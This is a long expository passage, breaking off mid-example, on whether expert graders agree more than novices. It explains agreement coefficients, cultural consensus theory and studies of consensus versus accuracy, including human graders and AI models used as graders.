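# Whether greater expertise produces greater agreement among graders

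## Expertise, agreement and how each is measured

Much skilled work consists of grading, in which a person, or increasingly an AI model, assigns a score, a label or a preference to something such as an essay, a scan or a chatbot's answer. Often there is no known correct answer to check the grade against. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) gives film reviews, instructors' grades and magistrates' sentences as examples of professional judgments that no outcome can prove right or wrong. People who depend on such judgments usually recruit experts, have several of them grade the same work, and take agreement as a sign of competence. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn went further in 1974 and made agreement a necessary condition of expertise. Using agreement this way assumes that greater expertise produces greater agreement. That assumption can be tested, but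 the result depends partly on who counts as an expert and how one measures agreement.

AI systems have made the question more pressing because so much of what they now produce is open-ended. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, tests AI agents on real freelance commissions, such as redrawing an engagement ring with a different stone. These commissions have no answer key. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), human evaluators compare the agent's files with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's work.

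Expert graders vary widely in how closely they agree. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) had two qualified examiners mark each of 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the British school exams for sixteen-year-olds. On a coefficient where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the examiners reached 0.84 in mathematics, 0.69 in science and 0.65 in English. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports that experts who scored conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management reached only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of calibration. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts rated AI answers to management problems, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.158. Showing whether expertise raised or lowered agreement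 would also require novices' grades of the same work.

### Agreement, consistency and accuracy

Agreement, or consensus, is how closely different graders' judgments of the same items match. Two tutors who both give an essay 62 agree about it. Consistency is how closely one grader's repeated judgments of the same item match. A tutor who gives the essay 62 in May and, having forgotten that mark, gives it 62 again in July is consistent. Accuracy, which many authors call validity, is how closely a judgment matches the correct answer or the quality the grader is trying to judge. If the essay deserves 55, two tutors who consistently give it 62 agree with each other but are both seven marks too high.

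Graders can be consistent and agree with one another but still differ from another group of graders. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* (2026), a Cambridge-led team had three AI models mark 761 psychology essays from three British universities, which university staff had already marked. When each model marked a sample again, it almost reproduced its original marks, with coefficients between 0.97 and 1.00. The models also agreed well with one another. Yet their combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for only 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

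Those percentages also measure agreement, in this case between machines and staff. They measure accuracy only if the staff were right, and OpRaise concedes that a routine exam mark is an imperfect measure of an essay's true quality. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, the technical paper on the same essays, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which correlations between pairs of human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. They also caution that two assessors can give the same mark while relying on entirely different evidence.

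Researchers can cleanly separate agreement from accuracy only when they have a reference answer, a correct answer established independently of the graders. A biopsy can provide one for a diagnosis made from a scan. Weiss and colleagues chose mental arithmetic and golf putting for their experiments because both have indisputably best responses. They observe that people who get a sum right must agree, but that people can also agree on a wrong answer.

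### Who counts as an expert

Studies of expertise identify experts by credentials, years of experience, peer opinion or measured performance. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, used all four in six workshops with 123 specialists from medicine, ecology and related fields. They scored qualifications from 0, for no tertiary education, to 7, for a relevant doctorate, and counted years of experience and professional publications. After brief introductions, participants rated one another from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do, then estimated five to ten quantities whose true values the researchers knew. Peer ratings rose with years of experience in every workshop but did not significantly predict accuracy in any of them. Studies that recruit experts by reputation may therefore select different people than studies that recruit by test results.

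Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise strictly, as knowledge of a particular field, acquired through training or experience, that leads to superior performance the expert can reproduce. They insist on performance because an astrologer may reason fluently and consistently from the stars to human affairs without any of the predictions coming true. Judged by credentials or reputation, that astrologer would still count as an expert.

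How a study defines expertise can strongly affect what it finds. Choosing only graders with a record of accurate judgment partly builds agreement into the sample, because accurate graders tend to give the same answer when a question has one right answer. Peer nomination may also increase agreement, but for a worse reason, if people tend to nominate colleagues who think as they do. Selecting by credentials brings together graders who learned from similar textbooks, which can produce agreement whether or not the textbooks are correct. Two astrologers of the same school, for example, should agree rather well. Length of service guarantees less. Larrick and Feiler point out that thousands of hours of undemanding practice leave people on a plateau, so a group of veterans may include some who stopped improving long ago.

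The comparison group also needs a careful definition. A novice is a beginner in the field, such as a medical student learning to read scans, while a lay grader comes from outside the field. Final-year students have already learned much of what their teachers know, so a study that compares them with specialists is comparing people at two stages of the same training. Lay graders may have quite different ideas of what makes the work good. Expertise is also specific to a field, so an experienced cardiologist is a lay grader of legal briefs. In this report, an expert is a grader with specialist training or experience in the field of the work. Most studies can apply this definition, which leaves open whether experts are accurate.

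### The main coefficients

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two graders give the same verdict. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, illustrate it with two experts who each sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate during labour into three categories:

| | Expert 2: normal | Expert 2: suspicious | Expert 2: pathological |
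|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1: normal** | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| **Expert 1: suspicious** | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| **Expert 1: pathological** | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The experts gave the same label to the 23 recordings on the diagonal, or 69.7%. Some of those matches would have come about by luck. Had each expert dealt out labels at random while keeping to the same totals, they would still have matched on about 32.6% of the recordings. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

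κ = (0.697 − 0.326) / (1 − 0.326) = 0.55

A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. All ten disagreements in the table are one category apart, so kappa rises to 0.66 if the penalty is proportional to the distance between labels, and to 0.77 if it is proportional to the square of that distance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar correction and works with any number of graders. It can be much lower than raw agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that when three experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer papers, at least two of them matched on 92% of the questions, while alpha was 0.34. Much of the gap arises because only two of the three experts had to match, which always happens on a question with two options.

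Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together. If one grader marks every essay exactly ten points below a colleague, their scores correlate perfectly but never agree. The Center for AI Safety found a similar problem with the automated judge it built for the Remote Labor Index. The judge ranked AI models almost as the human evaluators did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it greatly overestimated how often a client would accept the models' work. It put the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while the human evaluators put it at 6.25%. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

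The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. In its simplest form,

ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

where the error variance captures how far graders' scores scatter around each item's true score. Some versions count one grader's habitual severity as error and others leave it out. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a gap between the two kinds of figure as a sign that graders differ systematically. Statisticians unhelpfully call the version without severity the "consistency" ICC, although it compares different graders and involves no repeated judgments by the same one.

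### Why coefficients from different studies do not compare

The ICC depends on how much the items differ as well as on how closely the graders agree. Suppose that every grader's scores carry random error with a variance of 1. If the items differ widely, with a variance of 4, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. If the same graders score a batch of more similar items, with a variance of 0.5, the ICC drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33, even though the graders are just as good. If their errors are normally distributed, two graders will differ by about 1.1 points on an average item in either batch.

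Comparisons between experts and novices can mislead if the two groups grade different kinds of cases. Specialists may well see the doubtful cases that generalists refer to them, while students practise on clear contrasts. Because of this difference, one study could report agreement of 0.33 among specialists and another 0.80 among students, and a reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that training reduces agreement.

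Kappa has the same weakness. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that the version with squared penalties estimates an ICC, and that kappa can be near 0 in a uniform set of items even when weighted agreement is 85%. For example, two graders who each pass 92% of answers at random will match on about 85% of them, so 85% agreement between real graders with those pass rates is not evidence of skill.

For the university essays, OpRaise found an average gap of 5.2 marks between the combined AI mark and the human mark at both Cambridge and Nottingham, but the weighted kappa was 0.61 at Cambridge and 0.42 at Nottingham. Corsi and colleagues give the standard deviation of the human marks as 8.6 at Cambridge and 6.8 at Nottingham, and this narrower spread probably accounts for part of Nottingham's lower kappa. Spread does not explain all the differences among the three universities, though. Manchester Metropolitan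 had the widest spread, 11.2, but the lowest kappa, 0.33, because the AI and human marks there differed by 8.3 marks on average.

An ICC can also describe the average of several graders' scores, which is more reliable than a single grader's score. Corsi and colleagues measured agreement among the three AI models this way, and OpRaise reports the result as 0.91. The standard conversion gives about 0.77 for a single model, which is consistent with the kappas above 0.74 that OpRaise reports for each pair of models. Comparing the 0.91 with a figure for two individual human graders would overstate how well the models agree relative to the humans.

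For similar reasons, Vanbelle and colleagues advise against the popular tables that translate coefficients into words such as "fair" or "substantial". The two experts' kappas of 0.55, 0.66 and 0.77 all come from the same 33 pairs of labels, but on the scale that Fox and colleagues use, the lowest would count as moderate and the other two as substantial.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of whether experts agree more than novices has both groups grade the same items on the same scale. The spread of the items affects the agreement coefficient as much as the graders do, and the scale affects it too. If the two heart-rate experts had only separated normal recordings from all others, the same readings would have raised their agreement from 70% to 88% and their kappa from 0.55 to 0.74.

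Both groups need the same instructions, including the same rubric and the same amount of practice with it. Calibration rounds teach graders to apply a common rule, so if only the experts go through them, the effect of calibration will look like an effect of expertise. Graders in each group also have to score separately, because people who confer first will agree for reasons that have little to do with what they know.

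Finally, the researcher has to calculate the same coefficient for both groups, and for the same unit, whether single graders or averages. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, reports agreement between experts as a kappa with squared penalties and agreement between lay graders as an ICC. This mismatch does little harm, because the two coefficients estimate nearly the same quantity. A plain kappa for one group and a correlation for the other would have been useless for comparing them. Small samples are a more serious problem. On how far a reply endorsed the user's position, the experts' kappa was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so a lay figure of 0.20 or 0.60 would have been compatible with no difference between the groups. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of the items across the scale, together with both a raw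 and a chance-corrected measure of agreement, so that readers can tell whether a low coefficient comes from the graders or from the items they graded.

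## Why accurate graders agree, and why graders who agree can be wrong

Graders who are always right must agree on any item with one right answer. Real graders make mistakes, so their agreement depends on how often they are wrong and whether they are wrong about the same items. Graders who are rarely wrong must still agree most of the time, but graders who are often wrong can also agree closely if they make the same mistakes.

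### From accuracy to agreement

Consider yes-or-no items, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and two graders who are each right with probability p. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one grader on an item makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Both are right with probability p², and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². With only two possible answers, two wrong graders must give the same one, so

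agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two graders who are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of items, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rises to 68% when each is right 80% of the time, and to 90.5% when each is right 95% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, but accuracy forces some agreement even when they are not. If each grader errs on a share e of the items, the items that at least one of them gets wrong make up at most 2e of the total. On the rest, at least 1 − 2e, both are right and therefore agree. Geirhos and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, derived both ends of the range while comparing image-recognition networks with human observers. For graders with accuracies p₁ and p₂, agreement on yes-or-no items lies between |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and 1 − |p₁ − p₂|. Two equally accurate graders can therefore agree on everything, however poor they are:

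| Accuracy of each grader | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% |

When graders give scores, correlation replaces the share of matches as the measure of agreement. Suppose that each grader's scores correlate v with the true quality of the items. If we picture each set of scores as a direction in space, the correlation between two sets is the cosine of the angle between them, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. At v = 0.9, each grader's scores are about 26 degrees from the truth. Two such graders are at most 52 degrees apart, even if they err in opposite directions, so their scores correlate at least 0.62. In general, the minimum correlation between two graders is 2v² − 1. At v = 0.7, each grader is about 46 degrees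 from the truth, so the two can be slightly more than a right angle apart. The minimum is then −0.02, and a positive correlation is no longer guaranteed. If the graders' errors are independent, their correlation is v², which is 0.81 at v = 0.9 and 0.49 at v = 0.7.

By the same reasoning, low agreement is evidence of inaccuracy. When two graders disagree about an item, at least one of them is wrong, so a pair that disagrees on 32% of items must have an average error rate of at least 16%. At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined AI mark and the staff mark fell in different degree classes for 65% of essays. If each essay has one correct class, the average accuracy of the AI and the staff was at most 67.5%.

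If the scores of n graders have an average correlation of r with one another, their average correlation with the truth can be at most √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n). The scores of the sixteen experts who rated AI answers to management problems had an average correlation of 0.158 with one another. If they all rated the same answers, their average correlation with any single true scale of quality was at most 0.46. Either many of them were poor judges of that quality, or they were judging different qualities.

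### Why agreement does not establish accuracy

Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs of chatbot answers, the longer answer is better. Two graders who always pick the longer answer agree on all 100 pairs but judge only 60 correctly. Two other graders read the answers carefully, make independent mistakes and each judge 80 pairs correctly. They agree on only about 68. Choosing graders by how often they agree would therefore favor the first two, who each make twice as many errors.

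Correcting for chance does not help. If the longer answer comes first in half the pairs, kappa is 1.00 for the graders who go by length and 0.36 for the careful ones. Graders who follow the same bad rule do not match by luck, so kappa does not discount their agreement. They need not even follow the same rule. If one rewards length and the other rewards detail, they will often agree because longer answers tend to contain more detail, and such links between cues are central to the model of agreement in Broomell and Budescu (2009), *Why Are Experts Correlated?*

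Agreement on a single item is good evidence that the graders are right only if their errors are independent. When the two careful graders agree, they have a 0.64 / 0.68, or 94%, chance of being right, well above the 80% for either one alone. When the two length graders agree, the chance is still 60%. Someone who sees only the verdicts cannot tell which kind of pair produced them.

With reference answers, the two situations are easy to tell apart. Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called error consistency. It has the same form as kappa, but it replaces chance agreement with the agreement expected from two independent graders with the observed accuracies. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that this correction is necessary because accurate classifiers would agree more often than inaccurate ones even if they had nothing else in common. For the length graders,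 expected agreement is 0.52 and observed agreement is 1.00, so error consistency is 1. For the careful graders, expected and observed agreement are both 0.68, so it is 0. The measure is undefined for two graders who never err, since they have no errors to compare.

Discussion can also make errors less independent. According to *The Crowd Classification Problem*, exchanging opinions about a yes-or-no question tends to enlarge the majority whether or not the majority is right. Groups that start out mostly wrong therefore tend to become more wrong as they come to agree.

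Confidence is not a reliable safeguard either. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, paired people who had never communicated and, on each trial of a perceptual task, took the answer of the more confident one. This usually beat the better member of the pair, but it did worse when most participants were wrong, because people's confidence rose with how common their answer was, not with how accurate it was.

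Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, worked out when one can reasonably infer accuracy or competence from agreement. They simulated people who differed in skill but answered independently and without systematic bias. Under every distribution of skill they tried, answers that were closer together were more accurate on average and came from more competent people. The link to competence was always weaker than the link to accuracy, because a poor grader can happen to be right and a good one can make a mistake. If everyone is about equally skilled, being in the minority is mostly bad luck.

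They then found in experiments that people draw these inferences even when the conditions fail. In one experiment, 200 British participants saw numerical estimates by unknown players of an unspecified game. They rated the players' skill at 4.75 out of 7 when the estimates lay close together and 3.52 when they were scattered. Another 200 participants learned whether the players had worked alone or talked at length first, and were slightly more confident in the estimates that followed discussion. The researchers note that this may be sensible, since discussion often improves estimates.

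Participants' judgments in a third experiment are harder to defend on those grounds. They read that three experts had all invested in a stock and would profit if others believed it would reach a certain price. When these experts' forecasts were close to that price, their agreement was evidence of little besides their shared interest. It still raised their perceived accuracy by 0.89 points, compared with 1.88 points for experts with nothing to gain.

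### Estimating knowledge from agreement

Anthropologists often have to question people without knowing either the correct answers or which people know them. Cultural consensus theory estimates both from the pattern of agreement. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) introduced the theory in *Culture as Consensus*, using tennis as an example. They argued that players should agree more about the game than non-players, who have to guess at answers the players know.

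In their model, person i knows the answer to any question with probability Dᵢ, called that person's competence, and otherwise guesses at random among L options. Someone with a competence of 0.7 who answers five-option questions will be right on 76% of them, 70% from knowledge and 6% from lucky guesses. Two people match if they both know the answer, which has probability DᵢDⱼ. If at least one of them is guessing, they match with probability 1/L. The total is

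probability of a match = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

For two equally accurate graders on yes-or-no items, this is equivalent to the earlier formula. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a competence of 0.6, and the probability of a match is again 0.68.

The researcher can observe how often two people match, M, and solve for the product of their competences:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1)

One pair of people gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three people give three equations with three unknowns. In the authors' own data, three students answered the same 40 true-or-false questions. Call them A, B and C. A and B matched on 27 questions, A and C on 25, and B and C on 34. The products of their competences come to 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives the square of A's competence:

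0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70 = 0.125

A's competence is therefore about 0.35. The same steps give 0.99 for B and 0.71 for C. Marking the tests with the answer key and correcting for guessing gave competences of 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. The estimates based on agreement alone correctly identified A as the weak student, although they showed a larger gap between B and C than the answer key did. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, so the method finds the competences that fit best. It then works out the most probable answer to each question, giving more weight to the answers of more competent people.

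This calculation assumes that one answer key applies to everybody. It also assumes that people answer independently, so their answers resemble one another only because each resembles the key. Finally, it assumes that each person is equally competent on every question, which means the questions are equally hard. Romney and colleagues found in simulations that fairly large differences in difficulty did little damage. They found the method much more sensitive to people who confidently "know" wrong answers.

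The method worked well on ordinary factual questions. Romney and colleagues gave the 40 questions to 41 students at the University of California, Irvine. Competence estimated without the answer key correlated 0.93 with competence calculated from it, and the method recovered the correct answer to 39. It missed a false statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most of the students believed. The same comparison gave correlations of 0.98 and 0.89 on multiple-choice exams in two psychology classes.

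To check whether the model fits a set of data, researchers run a factor analysis of the corrected matches. If everyone draws on the same body of knowledge, the first factor should be several times larger than the second, and everyone should have a positive score on the first. For the 41 students, the first factor was about five times the size of the second.

When 24 townspeople in Guatemala sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, their answers passed the test, with the first factor accounting for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. When they sorted the same diseases by whether each needs a hot or cold remedy, their answers failed. The figures were 23% and 20%, and eleven people had negative scores on the first factor. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople shared no coherent beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

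People who pass this check share an answer key, but the key may be wrong. In the contagion data, 17 of the 24 townspeople classed polio as not contagious. That majority is good evidence for an anthropologist studying what the town believes, but a doctor would see it as a common mistake. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, likewise defines a respondent's cultural competence as closeness to the group's shared answers. That definition is sensible for finding out what a group thinks, but deciding which of two legal briefs is sounder requires graders who are right about the law.

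### What breaks when there are two camps

Suppose ten graders compare pairs of essays. Five always prefer the more concise essay, five always prefer the more thorough one, and the same essay is both more concise and more thorough in half the pairs. Graders in the same group always agree, while those in different groups agree half the time, so their agreement is 0 after correcting for guessing. Factor analysis then finds two factors of equal size, and the researcher knows that no single answer key fits all ten graders.

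The warning can fail when one camp is much larger than the other. If eight graders prefer concise essays and two prefer thorough ones, the factors have sizes of 8 and 2, a ratio of 4. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) gives a ratio above 3 as the usual sign of one shared culture, so the panel passes. The two graders in the minority receive a competence of 0, but if the client wanted thorough essays, they were the only ones grading what the client cared about. If the camps hold opposite views on every pair, the minority receives a negative competence, which the model does not allow.

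The same paper applied the check to panels of four personas, with a single language model playing all four as they answered moral dilemmas. Across 20 countries, the median ratio was about 23 for one model and 22 for another, and any two personas agreed on roughly 95% and 94% of the dilemmas, respectively. The authors wanted to know whether the panels had split into unrelated caricatures, and the check answers that question. But it would give much the same result if all four personas had inherited the same error from the model.

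Later versions of the theory allow for several answer keys. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends one such model, which handles continuous ratings. These models can separate the camps, but agreement data cannot show which camp is grading the quality the client wants.

### Tests against known answers

Several research teams have tested whether closeness to the group identifies accurate judges, using tasks where the correct answers were known or became known later. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, began with a formula. Suppose that two graders, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, each judge the same yes-or-no items as a colleague whose accuracy is p. If errors are independent, the difference between their rates of agreement with the colleague is

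(p₁ − p₂) × (2p − 1)

A grader who is ten percentage points more accurate than another will agree with a colleague six points more often if the colleague is right 80% of the time, equally often if the colleague is right half the time, and four points less often if the colleague is right only 30% of the time. The same pattern holds when agreement is averaged over many colleagues, so the graders who agree most with the group should be the most accurate, as long as the group is right more often than wrong.

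Kurvers and colleagues then calculated each person's average agreement with everyone else in four existing datasets and compared it with that person's accuracy:

| Task | Judges | Items | Rank correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to recall a woman after a mammogram | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Whether a skin lesion is a melanoma | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
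| Whether a political or economic event will happen | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

About 20 to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify good performers, who then did better than average on other items. The best judges made similar decisions, while weak judges erred in many different ways. Agreement with others was a sign of accuracy only on items that the majority got right, and not on the rest, called "wicked" cases in the study.

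In *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks* (2012), Lee, Steyvers and colleagues asked 70 undergraduates to put six sets of ten items in order, such as American holidays by date or countries by area. The students also predicted the final order of the 32 teams in the National Football League and the order in which 20 contestants would leave the television show *Survivor*. The paper's model assumes that everyone perceives the same underlying order, each with a different amount of random noise. It infers each person's noise from the pattern of agreement among the rankings, without using the correct order.

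Lower noise went with greater accuracy on all eight tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.95 on the knowledge questions and were 0.72 for football and 0.40 for *Survivor*. The students' ratings of their own knowledge were much less informative. Those made beforehand never correlated more than 0.31 with accuracy, and confidence afterwards never more than 0.61. The method ranks people but does not show how good any of them is, so the best of a poor group would still rank first. Lee and colleagues also warn that it is unlikely to work where most people share a false belief or where several answers are justified.

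In auditing, researchers and firms often use consensus as a stand-in for accuracy. Ashton asked in 1985 whether consensus implies accuracy in accounting studies, and *The relation between consensus and accuracy in low-to-moderate accuracy tasks* (Davis, Kennedy and Maines, 2000) examined whether experience affects the answer. Auditors estimated how often errors occur in three industries, a task they are known to find difficult. In manufacturing, auditors closer to the consensus were more accurate whatever their experience. In natural resources, this held only for auditors with more than 12 months' experience of the industry, and in banking only for those with more than 36 months'.

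Davis and colleagues found evidence that the less experienced auditors, who knew little about banks or mines, used the error rates typical of manufacturing as an educated guess. Because they made the same guess, they agreed with one another but were inaccurate. The tennis example assumes that people without knowledge guess at random, which keeps their agreement low, but these auditors shared a rule of thumb. Agreement could therefore have been about as high among inexperienced auditors as among experienced ones, even if only the experienced ones knew the industry.

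The least favourable results come from Cooke's *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), an analysis of 40 panels with 698 experts in all. For each of 586 quantities whose true values were known or later became known, the experts on a panel gave a middle estimate and a range they thought 90% likely to contain the true value. Cooke measured their statistical accuracy, which is high when the true values fall within the stated ranges about as often as they should. He concluded that expert agreement does not predict how well a panel performs. Panels whose middle estimates more often fell on the same side of the truth tended to have lower statistical accuracy, but the average of their estimates tended to have smaller percentage errors.

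Cooke also looked within each panel at whether experts' ranges contained or missed the same true values. On some panels the experts who agreed most with their colleagues in this respect were the most accurate, and on others they were the least accurate. The correlation between agreement and accuracy averaged −0.08 across the 40 panels, but it tended to be higher on panels that were more accurate as a whole (rank correlation 0.68).

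### Why the results differ

Kurvers and colleagues' formula accounts for much of the contrast with Cooke. The term (2p − 1) is negative when the rest of the group is wrong more often than right. Radiologists, dermatologists and the other judges in the four datasets averaged well above 50% accuracy, so better judges agreed more with the group. But on some of Cooke's panels, the experts were so overconfident that their ranges often missed the true value. An expert on such a panel who gave suitably wide ranges would capture values that colleagues missed, and would therefore count as disagreeing with them.

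Unlike the other measures, Cooke's compare each expert's estimate with the true value, so they cannot be calculated until that value is known. His results show that agreement in hits and misses can accompany either good or bad performance, but they do not directly test a method that selects experts by how similar their estimates are.

How well agreement identifies the better predictors also depends on how much people differ in skill. On the *Survivor* task, all but one of the students gave themselves the lowest possible rating for knowledge. If hardly anyone could predict the order, much of the difference in the students' accuracy would have been luck. That may be why agreement identified the better predictors less well there than on the other tasks.

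The mammograms raise a separate problem, because only 27 of the 155 women had cancer. Suppose that typical radiologists recall 80% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without. Two of them would agree on about 80% of cases. A radiologist who never recalled anyone would still agree with them on about 78%, because most women are healthy and are not recalled. Agreement would therefore barely distinguish a competent radiologist from one who missed every cancer. Kurvers and colleagues scored accuracy on the medical tasks by giving equal weight to cases with and without cancer, so a radiologist who recalled nobody would score no better than chance. The imbalance may partly explain the lower correlation of 0.56, although the skin images had a similar imbalance and a much higher correlation.

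Shared error can defeat the method even when the group is usually right. Kurvers and colleagues simulated groups whose members tended to follow one opinion leader, and found that the relation between agreement and accuracy grew weaker but nearly always stayed positive. They also acknowledge that the relation can break down if some graders' errors are more closely linked than others'. Suppose the two graders who always choose the longer answer, and are right 60% of the time, join a panel with three careful graders who are right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Every grader is right more often than wrong, and the careful ones are in the majority. Yet each length grader agrees with the other panel members 67% of the time on average, and each careful grader only 62%, because the length graders always agree with each other. The careful graders have the higher average only if there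 are at least five of them.

Another way to weight graders is by how much information their ratings carry, whether or not they side with the majority. Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, tried this on data from Community Notes, where users of the social network X add context to posts and rate one another's notes. They gave more influence to contributors whose ratings were consistently informative, including those who often disagreed with the consensus, and this improved predictions on held-out data.

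## Einhorn's conditions for expertise and the sources of agreement

In *Expert Judgment* (1974), Einhorn argued that experts should carry out each step of forming a judgment in much the same way. To grade a tumour, for example, a pathologist has to notice features of the tissue, decide how pronounced each one is, and combine them into a verdict on severity. If experts do each of these similarly, their verdicts will agree.

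### Einhorn's argument

A cue is any feature of an item that a grader uses in judging it, and a cue's weight is how much it counts in that judgment. Einhorn expected experts to begin by identifying the same cues and grouping them in the same way. If one pathologist treats two features of a slide as signs of a single process and another treats them as separate findings, they disagree about what the slide contains before either has considered severity.

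Experts should also measure the cues reliably, so that a pathologist who sees the same slide twice reports the same features both times. Finally, experts should give the cues similar weights and combine them in a similar way.

Judges who meet all these conditions start from nearly the same information and combine it in nearly the same way, so they must reach similar verdicts. If their verdicts differ widely, at least one of them has failed to meet a condition. On this account, agreement is necessary for expertise but not sufficient. Broomell and Budescu read Einhorn as equating expertise with agreement, especially in fields with no external standard of correctness, whereas Weiss and Shanteau deny that agreement is necessary.

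The argument is attractive because people can apply it without an answer key. Its least secure step concerns the weights, because very accurate judges must agree in their verdicts but can still weight the qualities of an essay differently. Essays with strong evidence usually have strong arguments too, so a tutor who looks mainly at evidence may give much the same marks as one who looks mainly at argument.

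### The three pathologists

Einhorn illustrated his conditions with three pathologists who examined biopsy slides and rated both features of the tissue and the overall severity of the disease. Comparing each pathologist's severity ratings with their own feature ratings provides an estimate of how much weight they gave each feature. Einhorn found that the three weighted the features very differently. The psychologist James Shanteau later gave the average correlation between the pathologists as 0.55.

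These specialists did not meet Einhorn's condition that experts weight cues similarly. This could mean that they were not fully expert, or that experts do not have to weight cues similarly. The correlation of 0.55 does not establish which is correct, because either different weights or inconsistent measurement would have lowered it.

In earlier work, published in 1972, Einhorn reported on pathologists who coded features in biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression equation that used the features they had coded did predict survival. The pathologists had measured informative cues but combined them badly when they rated severity.

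Agreement of 0.55 among the pathologists would not have revealed that their severity ratings were nearly useless for predicting survival. Three judges who correlate 0.55 with one another can have an average correlation with the truth as high as 0.84 or close to zero. The ratings may still have captured something else of value, since severity under the microscope is not the same as survival time.

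### A formula for agreement between two judges

To measure how much each of Einhorn's conditions contributes to agreement, Broomell and Budescu use a model in which each judge multiplies every cue by a weight, adds up the results and makes some random error. Their typical case is a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year. Everyone worked from the same five pieces of information, such as the number of pages of car advertising that quarter and the pages that advertisers had already committed to for the year. The correlation between two people's forecasts averaged 0.60.

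The model explains such a correlation by five quantities:

- N, the number of cues
- c, the average correlation between the cues
- s², the variance of a judge's weights, which is 0 if all cues count equally and reaches its maximum of 1/N if one cue counts for everything
- q, the correlation between the two judges' weights
- d, the ratio of noise to signal, meaning the variance of a judge's random error divided by the variance that the judge's scores would have without it

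Every judge sees every cue, and each judge's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In the symmetric case, where the two judges have the same s² and the same d, their scores correlate

r = [c + (1 − c)(1/N + (N − 1)qs²)] / {[c + (1 − c)(1/N + (N − 1)s²)] × (1 + d)}

The expressions inside the round brackets have a simple meaning. In the denominator, 1/N + (N − 1)s² is the sum of the squares of one judge's weights, which we can call S. In the numerator, 1/N + (N − 1)qs² is the result of multiplying the two judges' weights cue by cue and adding up the products. If we call this P, the formula becomes

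r = 1/(1 + d) × [c + (1 − c)P] / [c + (1 − c)S]

The factor 1/(1 + d) is a judge's consistency, the expected correlation between the judge's repeated scores for the same items. The other factor measures how well the two ways of weighting match. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the judges have identical weights, because P and S are then the same, or when the cues are perfectly correlated, because the weights then make no difference. Two judges in the symmetric model therefore cannot agree with each other more closely than each agrees with himself or herself.

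Noise lowers agreement, while correlated cues and similar weights raise it. Greater selectivity, meaning concentration on a few cues, lowers agreement unless the judges select the same ones. The formula does not include the truth, so its implications for agreement hold whether or not the judges use the right cues.

The model assumes that the two judges' random errors are independent, so the judges can share an error only through the cues and their weights. If both misread the same faint feature of a slide in the same way, they will agree more than the formula predicts.

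### Novices and experts with four cues

Suppose that graders mark essays on four cues: argument, evidence, structure and style. Novices do not know which matters most, so they give each a weight of 0.25, and their marks contain as much noise as signal (d = 1). Because all novices have the same weights, the matching factor is 1 and only noise limits their agreement:

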